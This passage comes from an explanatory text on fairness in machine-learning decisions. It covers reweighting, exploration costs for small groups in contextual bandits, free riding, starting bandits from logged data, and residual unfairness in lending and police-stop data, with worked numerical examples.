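so that in the weighted data every group has the same share of positive labels. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a disease that affects 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority, with the minority making up a fifth of the population. The overall rate is then 10.7%, so each sick person in the minority gets a weight of 10.7/13.5 ≈ 0.79 and each sick person in the majority a weight of 1.07. A model trained on these data underestimates the minority's risk.

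Across 3,000 simulated datasets, the share of sick minority members whom the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in missed cases between the groups shrank, but roughly three quarters of that reduction came from this increase. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it did not reveal the increase. The simulated labels were accurate, but if doctors diagnose fewer of the minority's real cases, the recorded rate is too low and the same weights may correct part of the error. Context-frequency weights avoid the increase in missed cases because they give everyone with the same context the same weight, whatever the outcome.

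### How many observations does the group need?

With rewards of 0 or 1, the standard error of group B's mean is about 0.10, with or without weights. Reducing it to 0.05 requires 0.21/0.05² = 84 observations, where 0.21 is the variance of a single reward. How long that takes depends on how often the learner tries the arm on group B, which makes up a fifth of arrivals. The table starts from zero observations and assumes that the arm is either 0.1 worse or 0.1 better than the alternative for group B.

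| | Propensity 0.1 | Propensity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed | 4,200 | 840 |
| Members of B who get the arm | 84 | 84 |
| Members of B who get the alternative | 756 | 84 |
| Total loss if the arm is worse by 0.1 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Total loss if the arm is better by 0.1 | 75.6 | 8.4 |

If the arm is worse than the alternative, collecting the same evidence loses the same amount of reward at either exploration rate. If the arm is better, slow exploration loses nine times as much, because hundreds of people get the inferior alternative in the meantime. A low exploration rate is therefore not the safer choice for a small group on which the learner has little data. The high rate should end once the estimate is precise enough, because otherwise the losses from a bad arm continue.

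Setting the same minimum propensity for every group would waste exploration here, because the estimate of group A's mean is already precise. It makes more sense to set the minimum by group or to use an uncertainty bonus like LinUCB's, provided the implementation computes the bonus from the actual number of observations rather than the weighted count.

Recruiting more members of group B can be even faster. The learner already has 20 observations, so with a propensity of 0.5 it needs about 128 more members to get the other 64. Group B then makes up a larger share of the sample than of the population, but context-frequency weights can correct this when someone needs a population average. These weights reduce the influence of a group with plenty of data, which adds much less noise than giving a few observations more weight.

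This calculation assumes that the recruits resemble the members of group B who arrive on their own, but extra data often come from elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using intensive care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added up to 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other".

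Tan and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing the additional data. The model's accuracy for a group had no statistically significant relation to the increase in the group's share of the training set, or to the similarity between the added patients and the hospital's own. The number of patients added from the group was also a poor guide. Accuracy was closely related to the gap between the model's average prediction for a group and the group's true average. Adding data and then recalibrating the predictions gave the best results. Each hospital's test set had only 400 patients, so some of the variation for the smallest groups may be due to chance.

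A pilot study could show whether recruitment is worthwhile. Alloula and colleagues found that a group's share of the data matters little when a model represents the groups almost identically. They propose measuring how differently the model represents the groups before deciding what data to collect.

### Who bears the cost of exploration?

Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, prove that a learner must try each arm at least on the order of $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds to keep its regret well below linear growth on every problem. But a "free rider" that sees another learner's choices and results can keep its regret below a constant, however long it runs. If two groups respond alike, the smaller one can benefit from the larger one's exploration in the same way.

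With contexts, this works if the free rider's context is a combination of other people's contexts with small coefficients. In the student example, with an intercept and the number of earlier courses as features, a student with two courses has the context (1, 2), which equals 2 × (1, 1) − (1, 0). The learner can predict this student's score as twice the mean for students with one course minus the mean for students with none. If both means are equally precise, the prediction has 2² + 1² = 5 times the variance of either mean. The prediction also depends on the linear model being right. With exercises, both means were 0.2, so the prediction is 0.2, but the true mean for students with two courses was 0.8. A group that differs most from everyone else gains least from others' exploration and has to explore more itself.

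The presence of a majority can even hurt the minority. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* illustrates this with drivers who cross one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can only use the top bridge. Among the minority, 95% can only use the bottom bridge and 5% can choose. When LinUCB learns from everyone, it has many observations of the top bridge, so it sends drivers who can choose over the bottom one, which has the larger uncertainty bonus. When it learns from the minority alone, the top bridge has the larger bonus, so it sends them over that one. If the top bridge is faster, the minority's regret stays constant without the majority but grows like $\sqrt T$ with it. If the bottom bridge is faster, the reverse is true.

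This harm is smaller than its growth rate suggests. The bridges differ by only $1/\sqrt T$ in reward, and only one driver in 400 has a choice. Over a million rounds, that is about 2,500 drivers who lose at most 0.001 each, or 2.5 in total. The example shows that more data can hurt a group, but it doesn't show that the damage is usually serious.

The paper also proves that if contexts vary enough, a greedy learner that updates in batches has nearly the lowest possible average regret for the minority, whether or not the majority is present. The proof adds random noise to every feature of every option. An exact indicator of group membership has no such noise, so the result does not cover a learner that needs separate coefficients for each group.

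If the groups share their data, the designer can also decide how to divide the burden of exploration among them. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains from sharing. The product is zero if any group gains nothing, so this rule gives every group a benefit when it is possible for all of them to have one.

### Starting from old records

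Logged data can replace some of the exploration. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision*, start a bandit with weighted averages from a log. In their example, a company places an advertisement below a video or an image, and its log covers 400 users.

| Placement | Users who like videos | Users who dislike videos | Plain average | Weighted average |
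|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below a video | 10% of 150 clicked | 2% of 50 clicked | 8% | 6% |
| Below an image | 12% of 50 clicked | 4% of 150 clicked | 6% | 8% |

The plain averages favour the wrong placement because users who like videos click more and mostly saw the advertisement below a video. Inverse-propensity weights reverse the order. The algorithm then gives each weighted average to an upper-confidence-bound learner repeatedly, as if each repetition were a real trial. The number of repetitions is the effective sample size, which here is 150 for each placement's 200 records, so the learner starts with wider confidence intervals than it would if every record counted as a trial.

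Ye and colleagues give an expected loss of 5.6 clicks for 10,000 new users with this method. Using the weighted log alone loses 52.3 clicks, because estimates from a log this small sometimes favor the wrong placement. A test that assigns the first 4,000 users at random loses 60.1. Their theorem gives little assurance in this case, because it requires roughly $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ trials to rule out an arm that is worse by $\Delta$. For the true difference of 3 percentage points, that is about 82,000 trials, so the 150 simulated trials barely affect the bound.

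Biased records can still be useful if they rank the best arm first. If the log did not record who likes videos, the company could only use plain averages, which would overstate the video placement by 2.5 points and understate the image placement by as much, on average. The combined error of 5 points exceeds the true difference of 3, so the log would do harm by making the worse placement look better.

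Starting from one average for everyone can also put a small group at a disadvantage. In the two-group example, the weighted log would provide about 346 simulated trials with a mean of 0.62. Group B's true mean is 0.3, so the learner would need many real trials to correct the estimate. Separate starting values would give group B 20 simulated trials with a mean of about 0.3. If the log contains no trials of an arm for some group, the learner can start without simulated trials and explore. Ye and colleagues make the same point about a version based on decision trees, which does not need overlap in the log because it keeps trying every arm.

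The experiments don't isolate the value of weighting on real data. On Yahoo's news records, a learner that started from logged data earned 21.1% more reward than LinUCB without that data, but the learner used ordinary, unweighted regression. In another test, the researchers deleted records to bias the log, and the weighted method did best. But the deletions depended partly on whether users clicked, and weights based on recorded features cannot in general correct that kind of bias.

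### People whom past decisions excluded

A rule that treats groups equally in the records can still treat them unequally in the population. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call the remaining difference *residual unfairness*. Suppose the application forms fully determined the decisions of the lender from the last section. A new rule that approves everyone whose form resembles an approved one accepts every reliable past borrower in both groups, so it looks perfectly fair in the records. But it still refuses 14% of all reliable applicants in group A and 73% in group B.

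More generally, Kallus and Zhou consider rules that set a separate threshold for each group so that equal shares of reliable people pass. If past decisions were stricter for group B, the reliable members of B in the records tend to have higher scores than reliable members of B in general, so a threshold based on the records is too high for B. Kallus and Zhou prove, under conditions that formalise this difference in strictness, that the adjusted rule still disadvantages the same group.

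Weighting the records by the ratio of target to recorded frequencies can correct the thresholds, but only if the features of people outside the records are known and everyone had some chance of being included. The lender has the refused applicants' forms but no outcomes for people like them, so it has nothing to reweight. It could approve a random 16 of the 160 people it would otherwise refuse in each group. Around 10 of the 16 would repay, and with weights of 10 they would represent the 96 reliable applicants whom the lender used to refuse. About six per group would default.

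Kallus and Zhou also studied police stops in New York. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon and adjusted it so that it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group among recorded stops. They then reweighted the stops to match the city's population by precinct and race, with weights of at most 10. After reweighting, the share of innocent people targeted was still 11% for White residents, but 14% for Black, 15% for Black Hispanic and 20% for White Hispanic residents. These figures assume that, within a precinct and racial group, the recorded reasons for suspicion are as common among all residents as among the people the police stopped. That is unlikely, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that error rates can be equal among recorded stops but differ across the city's population.
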